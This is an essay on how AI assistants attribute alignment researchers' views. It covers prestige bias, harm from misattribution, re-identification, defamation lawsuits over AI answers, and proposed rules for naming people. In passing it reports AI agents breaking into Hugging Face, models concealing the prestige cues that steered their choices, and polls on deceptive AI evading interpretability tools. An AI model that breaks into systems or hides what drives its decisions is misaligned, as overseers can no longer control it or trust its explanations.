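Other questions depend on evidence or judgment that readers can't inspect, such as how an unreleased model behaves or which line of research is most promising. The same is true of Christiano's rough 10% estimate of the risk of AI takeover within a year. It has no derivation for readers to check, so they need to know who made the estimate and how that person's earlier forecasts turned out.

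Many disputes contain both kinds of question. Readers can assess for themselves the argument that today's methods depend on people checking a model's work, but not a guess about how soon researchers will find a replacement for those methods. An assistant could explain the argument without naming anyone and say who made the guess.

Track records also need care, because a summary of someone's record consists of attributions, any of which can be wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, examines Yudkowsky's past views on AI. Its author later wanted to clarify one criticism and either qualify or drop another, because commenters had pointed out a more favorable reading of what Yudkowsky had argued.

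### What might reduce the effect

Only some of the obvious remedies have direct evidence behind them in these studies.

| Remedy | Tested on people | Tested on models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving names out | Yes | Yes |
| Giving the argument before the name | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Naming several holders of each view | No | No |
| Giving names only on request | No | No |
| Telling the model to ignore prestige | Does not apply | Yes |

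Leaving names out works as long as readers don't recognize the argument. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could name who wrote 6 of the 10 papers in their study, so they also changed the titles and abstracts. Many alignment researchers would recognize a colleague's argument just as easily.

If a report gave names only on request, readers could consider an argument before learning whose it is. But this might mostly delay the name's influence on their judgement, because the readers who ask may be the ones who care most about names.

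Three results suggest that the simple remedy of putting the argument first in every answer is not enough on its own. The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' main comparison had read the paper's title and abstract before they saw a name, and the name still made a large difference. Mammen and colleagues placed the endorsement after the question, and it still influenced the models. In an exploratory test by Loi, models rated an argument with no source and then rated it again under various names. The ratings stayed the same in eight runs but changed in others. None of the three compared answers that give the name first with answers that give it last, so the remedy could still help somewhat. It might work better if readers had to record their own judgment before seeing the name.

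Naming several holders of a view makes an answer depend less on one person's fame. But people tend to become more confident when more sources agree, so listing more names for one side could introduce a new bias. The people named would also need to have similar standing. In the laureate experiment, rejection rates differed by 26 percentage points between Smith's name and no name, and by 43 between Smith's name and Inoua's. Naming a famous researcher for one view and a newcomer for the other could therefore be less fair than naming only the famous one.

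Telling a model to ignore prestige does not reliably work. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, had eight models choose the best of ten papers for a research question. Swapping details such as citation counts and journals between prestigious and obscure papers changed 39% of the choices. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, but the choices tended to follow the prestigious details.

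When told to ignore prestige, the models stopped mentioning it much faster than they stopped responding to it. A mild version of the instruction even made GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 change their choices more often. A model's explanation that doesn't mention prestige is therefore weak evidence that prestige didn't affect its choice.

Mammen and colleagues had some success with a more direct method. They subtracted a pattern associated with expert-sounding text from a model's internal activity, and the model then did better when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This method requires access to the model's internals.

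It is easier to hide the name from the model while it judges the argument. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend this for journals, and a press release on idw, a science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study suggests asking a model the same question with and without the source. An assistant could rate each argument in a separate step without seeing any names, then add the attributions afterwards. None of these studies tested that whole procedure, but it would at least keep the assistant from taking Halvorsen's reputation into account before the reader does.

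## What an attribution does to the person named

When an assistant names Halvorsen, its answer can affect her as well as the reader. A funder, recruiter or reporter who reads that she expects today's alignment methods to fail may treat her differently, whether or not that is her view.

### How an attribution reaches its subject

Suppose an assistant drops the "unless" clause from Halvorsen's view, so that she seems to think nothing could make today's methods work on far more capable systems. A colleague looking for ways to check work that people cannot follow may decide not to invite her onto the project, although this is the research she hopes will succeed. A recruiter for a similar team may leave her off the shortlist, and a grantmaker may wonder why she wants money for a problem she considers hopeless. None of them has to explain the decision in detail, so Halvorsen would get an ordinary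 rejection or hear nothing.

Her employer may care more about the capacity in which she spoke. If the answer presents her as speaking for her laboratory, a manager may ask who authorized the statement. If it reports a doubt that she expressed only at work, the manager may ask who leaked it. A reporter who copies the answer into an article makes the error public.

An attribution can also reach people who dislike the view or the person. The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over false statements by its AI products, says the statements have made him fear an attack on himself or his family. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, recounts this allegation without endorsing it. Starbuck's complaint also mentions death threats, but the judge's summary does not connect any of them to an AI answer.

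Gossip and careless journalism can do all of this too, but Halvorsen can find a newspaper article about herself and write to the editor. An assistant may give the same wrong answer to many people in private conversations that she never sees.

Suppose people ask an assistant about a researcher's view 2,000 times a year and 5% of the answers misstate it, so 100 people get a wrong answer. If each of them has a 1% chance of mentioning it to her, there is a 37% chance that nobody will (0.99¹⁰⁰). If she asked the assistant about her own view ten times, there would be a 60% chance that every answer was right (0.95¹⁰). Even if she discovered the error, she would have no way to reach the other people who had read it.

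Starbuck's case shows how hard it is to find these readers. His complaint mentions two people who approached him about what Google's AI had told them, but does not identify either. His lawyer acknowledged in court that he would probably have to name them later. The only figure for the total audience, 2,843,917 people, came from Google's AI. Google argued that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then rely on it for this number. Adams accepted the figure for the time being, because at that stage she had to consider only what was possible.

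### Harm with evidence and harm without it

The most specific evidence of harm comes from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer, who ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false.

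These are still allegations, but a court can test them by asking the customer. There seems to be no documented case of an alignment researcher losing a job or a grant because an assistant misdescribed their opinion. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the researcher would rarely find out. The harm is plausible because few people hire or make grants in the field, but nobody has measured how common it is.

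### Why leaving out the name may not help

Describing people instead of naming them may not protect them, because about 600 people do technical work on AI safety and a few details can be enough to identify one of them. For example, an assistant might write of an invented company, Larkfield, that "a researcher at Larkfield who works on detecting deception, and who used to work at a government institute, thinks the company's safety tests are inadequate."

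| Who fits the description | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researchers | 600 |
| ...who work at Larkfield | 40 |
| ...on detecting deception | 6 |
| ...and used to work at a government institute | 1 |

Each fact seems harmless alone, and even the last might fit 30 people in the field. Together, three unrelated facts that each apply to one person in eight will narrow 600 people to about 600/8³, or 1.2. This happens in much larger populations too. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

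Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a standard called k-anonymity for publishing records about people. A set of records meets it if every combination of identifying details in the set matches at least k people. With k = 5, the assistant could not mention all three facts about the Larkfield researcher, but it could mention the other two without the past job, since six people fit them. Replacing "Larkfield" with "a large AI company" might not be enough. If 25 people at such companies work on detecting deception and four of them came from government institutes, the description would fit only those four.

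The standard has known weaknesses, and a small field makes them worse. If five of the six people at Larkfield have publicly defended the safety tests, any reader who knows this can identify the sixth as the critic. Two answers can also identify someone when combined. One might attribute the criticism to someone at Larkfield who works on detecting deception, which fits six people, and another to someone who left a government institute, which fits 30. Each description meets the standard, but only one person fits both. An exact quotation can also identify the person if they ever published the same words.

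A large enough group doesn't always protect its members either. "All six people on the team doubt the tests" applies to six people, but it still reveals what each of them thinks. If only one of the six has doubts and a manager guesses at random who it is, the manager will be wrong five times out of six, and someone who never criticized the tests may suffer for it. That person couldn't discover the problem by searching for their own name.

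The law recognizes that readers can identify someone a text doesn't name. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI-written search summaries (AI Overviews) that linked two related publishing companies to scams (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that the text didn't name one of the companies and mentioned the other only in parentheses. The court still barred Google from repeating most of the claims about either company.

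The Axios reporter who described doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI chose how much to disclose about each anonymous source. If an assistant adds a team or former employer that it found elsewhere, it may expose someone the article kept hidden, or point to the wrong person. An employee could lose their job as a result, and the reader learns little more about the dispute.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

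On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

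The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they described their dismissals and their concerns about AI. They wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the firings, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

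Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no more details. If his account is right, the two sides may partly be describing the same conduct, which OpenAI considers mishandling information and he considers safety work.

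The case doesn't establish that people lose their jobs for dissenting. To test that, someone would have to compare the three with employees who handled information in similar ways but had not criticized the company, and outsiders don't have those records. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out that possibility either, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. The researchers say they fear the chilling effect, but nobody has published a measurement of it. It could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who can't see the evidence may keep quiet to be safe.

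AI assistants will describe these dismissals to people who may be deciding whether to hire the three researchers. "OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns" presents the researchers' belief as a fact. "OpenAI fired them for leaking" is also wrong, because the company did not use that word in the statements quoted, and someone can mishandle information without giving it to the press. Headlines have a similar problem. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* includes only the company's reason, while the Associated Press title refers to a "dispute over AI risks", which the company says was not the reason. An accurate sentence about why they were dismissed has to include both accounts.

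### Defamation suits over AI answers

People have begun to sue AI companies over false answers. Most of the best-known US cases are still at an early stage.

| Case | Latest reported decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | What reasonable care requires of an AI developer |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Returned to state court, January 2026 | Whether Google defamed the company |
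| Starbuck v. Google | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Whether he can prove his allegations |
| Keene v. Google | Three of four statements may proceed, September 2026 | Whether Google was at fault |

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit and received the invented accusation after several failed attempts to get one.

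The court rejected the claim for three reasons, according to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes knew it had done so here. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. His lawyer argued that a careful person would not release a system that invents false statements about people, but the judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, as the ABA Journal reported.

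Goldman points out that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind have little future. He also expects industry standards to favor the largest developers, since they effectively set those standards.

But courts have since declined to apply the Walters decision to search results, at least early in a case. James Keene, an author and television producer, says Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling by Judge Thomas Durkin. The summaries cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain the false statements, and Google argued that users could easily have checked it. Durkin answered that people who search for someone's net worth want facts, and that a citation suggests they need no further research. Onweller and colleagues' study suggests unsupported citations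 like these are common.

Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received an apology each time. According to Bot Mutiny's report on the court filings, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of October 14 alleges that false statements were still appearing in late September 2026. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint.

Starbuck's suit also depends on his earlier warnings to Google. He first complained publicly about its AI in December 2023, and he sent its legal department two notices in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements in his suit came after those notices, and Google does not argue that any of them is true. Because both sides treat him as a public figure for now, he must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Adams has not decided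 whether Starbuck can prove this. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he dropped that case.

Wolf River may have the strongest claim of the four, because it doesn't appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost sales. The January ruling was only about which court should hear the case. Google had waited too long to move it to federal court after receiving a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages.

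### When the answer counts as the company's own words

Under German law, a search engine is directly responsible for its own statements but usually liable for other people's pages only if it fails to act after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that AI Overviews are Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's three reasons: the overviews are worded independently of their sources, they contain claims found in none of those sources, and treating them as search results would leave the people they harm without a remedy.

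The publishers' experience before the ruling supports the last reason. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The summary had changed by the time of the judgment, but the court thought the system could generate similar claims again, according to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026). The court backed its order with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

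The order is an interim injunction, and German courts have not settled the question. The law firm SKW Schwarz contrasts the Munich judgment with a trademark ruling by a Berlin court four days later. The Berlin court found that AI-written texts about cheaper versions of branded perfumes were a way of presenting search results and not Google's own advertising. Those texts closely followed the pages they linked to, whereas the Munich texts included claims not found in the linked pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, also describes rulings by courts in Hamburg and Hamm against AI providers. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter nationwide.

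### Why a misdescribed opinion is rarely defamation

All these suits concern alleged crimes, fraud or similar misconduct. Suppose an assistant tells a grantmaker that Halvorsen thinks today's methods will "certainly" fail, when she said "probably". The statement is false, and she might lose a grant because of it. Under Delaware law, as Adams summarizes it, a defamation claim has five requirements, and Halvorsen would have trouble meeting most of them.

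| What Halvorsen would have to show | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| The statement is defamatory | Respected researchers hold the view that the assistant gave her |
| Someone else received it | She may never learn who did |
| It refers to her | None, if the answer names her |
| The recipient would understand it as defamatory | A grantmaker may simply disagree with the view, or share it |
| It injured her | A grant application can fail for many reasons |

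If she often speaks in public about AI risk, a court might also treat her as a public figure for that debate. She would then have to show that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is very hard for one adverb in one private answer. If she reported the error and it happened again, the report might help her.

Some misattributions come closer to defamation. If an assistant says that Halvorsen privately thinks her laboratory's published results are false, or that she shared confidential documents, it implies that she is dishonest in her work. An invented quotation that made her look incompetent could have a similar effect. But ordinary mistakes about her research opinions, such as exaggerating her confidence or giving a view she has abandoned, usually imply nothing disgraceful. Some US states also allow claims for a false and highly offensive portrayal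 even if it does not damage the person's reputation, but these claims generally require wide publicity, and a private chat may not count.

German law is more protective. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the novelist Heinrich Böll over a television commentary that had misquoted him. It held that freedom of expression does not cover false quotations, and that someone who interprets an ambiguous statement must make clear that it is an interpretation. The case involved a harsh public attack, so it doesn't show that a German researcher would win a lawsuit over a wrongly added "certainly". But the principle fits misattribution well, because the injury to Böll was that people would take the wrong words as his own.

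### Data protection and the use of a name

European data protection law fits ordinary errors better because it doesn't require damage to a reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date, and it gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed. In principle, this could cover an attribution that is outdated or omits a condition. The Munich court could not apply the regulation because it protects people and the claimants were companies, but that obstacle wouldn't apply to a researcher.

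The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules with complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. In March 2025 it complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, in an answer that included real details about his life. Complaints to regulators don't by themselves establish what the law requires. A developer can block an answer about someone or have the assistant search the web, but neither removes the error from the model's weights. A regulator could also check a date of birth much more easily than whether "probably" or "certainly" better describes what Halvorsen thinks.

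A company can also misuse someone's name without describing their opinions at all. Grammarly, which makes writing software, faced a lawsuit in 2026 over Expert Review, a feature that put real experts' names to generated advice. Many US states give people some control over the commercial use of their names, known as a right of publicity. Someone suing under this right mainly has to show that a business used their name for its own benefit without permission, and doesn't have to show that the words were false or shameful.

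If a product presents generated comments on a reader's draft as Halvorsen's, no source can support them, because she has never seen the draft. She might therefore win a right-of-publicity claim even if the advice is good. Reporting that she made an argument on a podcast, by contrast, is ordinary commentary that a listener can check. A publicity claim probably wouldn't help her against an assistant that misreports her published view while answering a question, because the law leaves far more room for discussing people than for selling products under their names.

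Most everyday misattributions therefore fall outside defamation and publicity law, and data protection law has not yet been shown to correct them reliably. Researchers depend mainly on how careful developers are and whether there is a practical way to correct the record.

### What people lose when assistants leave them out

Many researchers welcome a correct attribution. Suppose Renn wrote a little-read post explaining why a common safety test would miss some kinds of deception. If an assistant describes the argument and links to his post, a grantmaker may read it and discover someone worth funding. An error in the attribution could also reach a grantmaker and harm him. Being named also lets him answer objections and point to newer work.

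Leaving everyone's name out favors well-known researchers. If Halvorsen has since popularized Renn's argument, many readers who see it without a name will assume it is hers, giving her credit she doesn't need and leaving Renn with none. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern in 1968, arguing that well-known scientists tend to receive too much credit for work that others shared in or did first.

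Some people also take risks to attach their names to a view. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed signed their letter, and Christiano published a personal statement when he joined the company's board. An assistant that reduced these to "some insiders have concerns" or "a board member has commented" would protect nobody, since all four had already gone public, and it would hide who was accountable for the statements.

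Credit helps little-known researchers the most, but an error can also hurt them a lot, because few other pages about them exist to contradict it. Models are also more likely to make errors about them. An assistant can reduce the risk by crediting the document and saying less about the person's beliefs. "Renn made this argument in a 2025 post" is easier to check than "Renn believes this," and it stays true if he changes his mind. If he posted under a pseudonym, the assistant can credit the pseudonym without trying to work out who he is.

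## Rules an assistant could follow

The law corrects few misattributions, so the people named depend mostly on developers to design assistants that attribute positions accurately. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave, but neither company seems to have a rule specifically about naming researchers. Encyclopedia editors, news agencies and meeting organizers have faced similar choices for much longer.

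### Rules that already exist

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Models must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. They may repeat generally public information about public figures if it is unlikely to cause harm, and "when possible, citations should be used to validate any provided personal data". The rule on private information would protect Halvorsen if she had voiced a doubt only to colleagues and someone leaked it, but it has little bearing on views she has published.

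Users and developers cannot override the privacy rule, but they can change the rules on disputed questions. By default, models should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and give each view space in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. They should also omit uncertain details that an answer doesn't need, which often include names.

OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. By this ranking, leaving out a name is better than giving the wrong one, even with a "probably" attached. But an assistant can't use the ranking to decide how sure it needs to be before giving a name, because the ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

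OpenAI has since updated the document twice, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when someone asks why Halvorsen holds a view she has never expressed. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully behave as described.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty and argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" than it is for a person. It also wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to be able to argue for a position in terms its holders would endorse. This last ability resembles passing the Ideological Turing Test, which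 doesn't measure whether a position is attributed to the right person or organization.

Wikipedia's policy on living people is stricter. Editors must remove contentious claims, even flattering ones, that lack a good source "immediately and without waiting for discussion". They may not use blogs, podcasts or social media posts as sources about a living person unless that person wrote or published them. An assistant following this policy could cite Halvorsen's own post about her view, but not Renn's post describing it. The policy suits alignment well because much of the debate takes place on blogs.

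Wikipedia also asks editors to name the source of an opinion in the sentence itself, and discourages phrases like "some people think". It makes an exception for settled facts, since "according to Halvorsen" can make a fact look like one person's opinion. These rules protect readers and the people described, but Wikipedia also has thousands of other editors who can notice a bad sentence, while usually only one person sees an assistant's answer.

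A reasonable rule would let an assistant attribute a view to "some researchers" only when it has found at least one person who holds it. This adapts the Associated Press's policy on unnamed sources, which protects readers from claims that nobody has to answer for. The AP lets reporters rely on an unnamed source only for "information and not opinion or speculation". The information must be vital to the story and unavailable on other terms, and the source must be reliable and placed to know it directly. Applied literally to an assistant, the policy would rule out "some researchers doubt this", because a doubt is an opinion, and that seems too strict for a summary of a debate. But an assistant still needs some restriction, because a reporter knows who the unnamed source is, while an assistant that writes "some researchers" may have nobody in mind.

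Under the Chatham House Rule, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speaker. The rule protects candor, and it covers affiliations because a description can identify someone. It does not apply to signed public posts. But if someone breaks the rule by publishing who said what, an assistant that repeats the name makes the breach worse.

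### Six designs compared

Developers could combine these ideas in many ways. The table compares six simple designs.

| Design | What goes in | What the reader gets | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never name anyone | Arguments and positions | The reasons for each view | Nobody can check who holds a view, and authors get no credit |
| Name only on request | The same, with names held back | A chance to judge the argument first | The second answer still needs a rule for choosing names |
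| Name only with a dated source that states the view | Statements the assistant has opened and read | A name, a date and a link | It misses people who publish little, and the source may be outdated |
| Report survey shares without names | Poll results | A rough idea of how common each view is | Results depend on the wording and on who answered |
| Use statements that researchers write and update | Entries written by the holders | The holder's own wording | Many people won't write one, or will forget to update it |
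| Name freely with a warning | Anything from training memory or a search | The most names | The reader can't tell which names are wrong |

Never naming anyone is the simplest rule to enforce, but it keeps an assistant from answering ordinary questions, such as what Halvorsen thinks when someone pastes in her post. The rule also doesn't prevent an assistant from misstating the views themselves. If it exaggerates what the pessimists believe, readers get a false picture of the debate whether or not it names a pessimist.

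Holding names back until someone asks works better in a conversation than in a written report, where the reader may have no chance to ask. Waiting to be asked may even increase errors, because a direct request for a name may lead a model to guess.

Requiring a dated source would prevent many of the errors that come from training memory, but readers benefit only if the product shows its sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 14,000 real conversations with assistants that could search the web. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and it answered 34% of the time without explicitly fetching anything. Perplexity's Sonar opened about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. If the page that states Halvorsen's view is one of those left uncited, the reader can't check the attribution. Those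 products are old now, and Strauss and colleagues attribute the missing citations to product design rather than technical limits, so developers could fix the problem.

A specific caution, such as "This comes from a 2023 post, and a search found nothing newer," works better than a warning on every answer because it shows readers which attributions to doubt. If a general warning made readers rely half as much on every attribution, it would halve the harm from wrong names but also the benefit from right ones, so the ratio of benefit to harm would stay the same.

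### What a survey can and cannot replace

The 2026 polls by CaML show the appeal and the limits of survey data. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) reports a June poll of forum readers on disputed questions. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a second round in July, in which a panel of researchers answered first. The forum poll drew 1,444 votes on 15 questions, or about 96 per question.

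CaML noted that its 14 named panelists were answering as individuals, not for their employers. Its charts show each panelist's answer as an unlabeled dot, which hides who holds which view only when the panelists disagree. If all 14 dots had fallen on the same side, readers would know which side each panelist was on.

The 84% of forum voters who expected deceptive AI systems to evade interpretability tools includes everyone who answered above neutral, from slight agreement to complete certainty. The panel's average also leaves out conditions. One panelist expected evasion only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave models a lot of control over training, such as the training of their successors.

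The panel was also small. Its 14 answers to that question had a standard deviation of 2.6, so the margin of error on the average is about 2.16 × 2.6/√14, or 1.5 points. Even if the panelists had been a random sample of researchers, the average of +0.4 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from −1.1 to +1.9 on the ten-point range.

The panelists were not a random sample, as the commenter who questioned the panel's makeup pointed out. Their strong interest in animals and suffering could explain the panel's widest gap with the forum, which was over s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). Asked whether work on s-risks was more valuable at the margin than work on existential risks, the panel averaged +1.2 and forum voters −1.2. An assistant that reported "experts favor work on s-risks" would be describing only the experts CaML chose.

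People also understood the questions differently. In a comment on the CaML poll, one reader wrote that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another had to change an answer after learning what a question meant. CaML acknowledges that it can't tell neutral respondents from unsure ones.

A survey is the best source for how common a view is, which a list of names can't show. An assistant that cites one should give the question's wording, the date, and a description of who answered, and should not use the results to infer what a particular respondent believes.

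### Statements that researchers maintain themselves

Some surveys in other fields publish named answers with respondents' consent. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of economists whether they agree with a statement, then publishes each person's answer and confidence, often with a comment. Readers get the holder, claim, strength, date and source directly from the economist. The PhilPapers surveys similarly let philosophers make their answers public.

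Alignment doesn't seem to have an equivalent that covers many researchers and that they update themselves. PauseAI and others have compiled lists of people's estimates of the risk from AI, but the people listed didn't compile them. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing is good evidence that they accepted that sentence, but it doesn't show how likely each of them thinks extinction is. Alexander's list of his opinions about AI comes closer to what an assistant needs, but it covers only him.

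Researchers could answer a few standard questions on a shared site, with space for conditions, and answer them again every six months. Entries that nobody had reconfirmed within a year would appear in the past tense. Researchers might give more polished answers there than on a podcast, and busy or cautious ones might not take part, so the site should supplement their other statements.

### How sure an assistant should be

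Let B be the value of a correct attribution, compared with describing the same view without a name, and let H be the cost of a wrong one. If an attribution is right with probability p, naming the holder gains pB − (1 − p)H on average. This is positive when

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong name does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be more than 90% sure before naming anyone. This is the same calculation as in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule, but here B and H depend on the person and the question. The numbers in this table are invented to show how much difference that makes.

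| Attribution | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive's view, from a published essay | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A researcher's view, from a signed post | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| A fifth name for a view that already has four | 0.2 | 9 | 98% |
| A junior employee's view, inferred from where they work | 0.5 | 50 | 99% |

A chief executive can correct a mistake about their essay through a press office and a large audience, and many other pages will contradict it. A junior employee may have published nothing that contradicts a mistake about their views, and a manager who believes the mistake can end their career. Reporting an inferred view also has less benefit, because it gives the reader no argument or document to examine. An assistant that guesses someone's opinion from their employer is far less than 99% sure of it. The assistant should still be careful with the chief executive's views,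 despite the lower threshold, because it can open the essay and be much more than 67% sure.

An assistant could set a high threshold for naming a fifth person who holds a view. Readers who already know of four learn less from another name, but a wrong attribution could harm the fifth person as much as the first.

The formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The reader gets most of B, and the person named suffers most of H. Suppose an assistant tells 100 readers what Halvorsen's view is and gets it right for 90 of them. With B = 1 and H = 9, those 90 readers gain one unit each, and Halvorsen loses 90 units from the 10 wrong answers. The total is zero, but Halvorsen might reasonably object to being harmed for other people's convenience. Credit for her work can offset some of her loss, especially if she wants publicity. The uneven split is still a reason to set the threshold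 above the break-even point for people who haven't sought a public role.

The split also distorts what developers learn. Users can rate an answer, but the person it describes usually never sees it. If a developer noticed only a tenth of the harm, H would appear to be 0.9 instead of 9, and the threshold 47%.

A threshold is only as good as the assistant's estimate of p. Suppose the assistant names people whenever it feels 95% sure but is right only 85% of the time. If H is nine times B, naming someone then does a net 0.5B of harm on average (0.85B − 0.15 × 9B). Reaching 90% for a whole attribution also takes about 98.3% on each of its six parts, if errors are independent. Feeling confident is a poor guide to whether an attribution is that reliable, so checking specific evidence is safer.

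### A procedure, and the opening question again

An assistant could go through these steps for each person it is thinking of naming:

1. Find a statement of the view by the holder, and read the passage around it. If the only source is someone else's account, credit that account ("according to Patel") or leave the name out.
2. Note the date, then search for later statements by the same person. A view on a fast-moving subject such as AI timelines needs a newer source than a general outlook does.
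3. Settle the capacity. Treat the view as the person's own unless the source shows that they were speaking for an organization.
4. Keep the strength and the conditions, and compare the finished sentence with the source. A working link is not enough.
5. Say how the people named are connected, if the connection could explain their agreement.
6. If any of this fails, describe the view without a name, and without details that would identify the person.

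The opening question was whether today's alignment methods will still work on much more capable AI systems. An assistant that skipped the steps might give the following answer, which is misleading about all four people.

> Jan Leike of Anthropic says alignment increasingly looks solvable, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI agrees that current methods are enough. But Anthropic's Evan Hubinger says alignment remains a hard problem, and OpenAI's Paul Christiano thinks no current approach will work.

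The answer makes Leike an ally of Garriga-Alonso and an opponent of Hubinger, though Leike and Hubinger both distinguish present models from much more capable ones. Garriga-Alonso has left FAR.AI. Christiano's reported view leaves room for success, and he was not speaking for OpenAI. None of the statements has a date. With the procedure, the answer might read:

> Some researchers expect today's alignment methods to carry over to future systems, because the methods have worked better than expected and developers can correct mistakes from one model to the next. Others expect the methods to fail once systems do things people cannot follow, because they rely on people checking the results. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks current strategies will be enough, according to a Transformer article from early 2026. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that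 simple interventions steer current models well, but that many current approaches will not work the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who has thanked Leike for comments on his writing, wrote in November 2025 that he was still very worried about future models, and in September 2026 that "we" did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, according to Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to their November 2026 interview. Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but was speaking for himself. Four people are too few to show how common each view is.

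The new answer is several times as long, which is a drawback, but someone who wants a quick explanation could stop after the first paragraph, which gives both arguments before any name can influence the reader. The attributions to Garriga-Alonso and Christiano are the weakest because both rely on another person's summary. The assistant should use the researchers' own words instead if it can find them. It could also drop Hubinger, since he and Leike are colleagues and his name adds less than an outsider's would.

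### Who can ask for a correction

Even a careful assistant will sometimes be wrong, so the people it describes need a way to correct it. Halvorsen should be able to correct any account of her own views. Renn should also be able to report a mistake about her views, but only by citing something she said, because his own summary could be another misattribution. Her employer can confirm that she wasn't speaking for the laboratory, but it has no authority over what she thinks.

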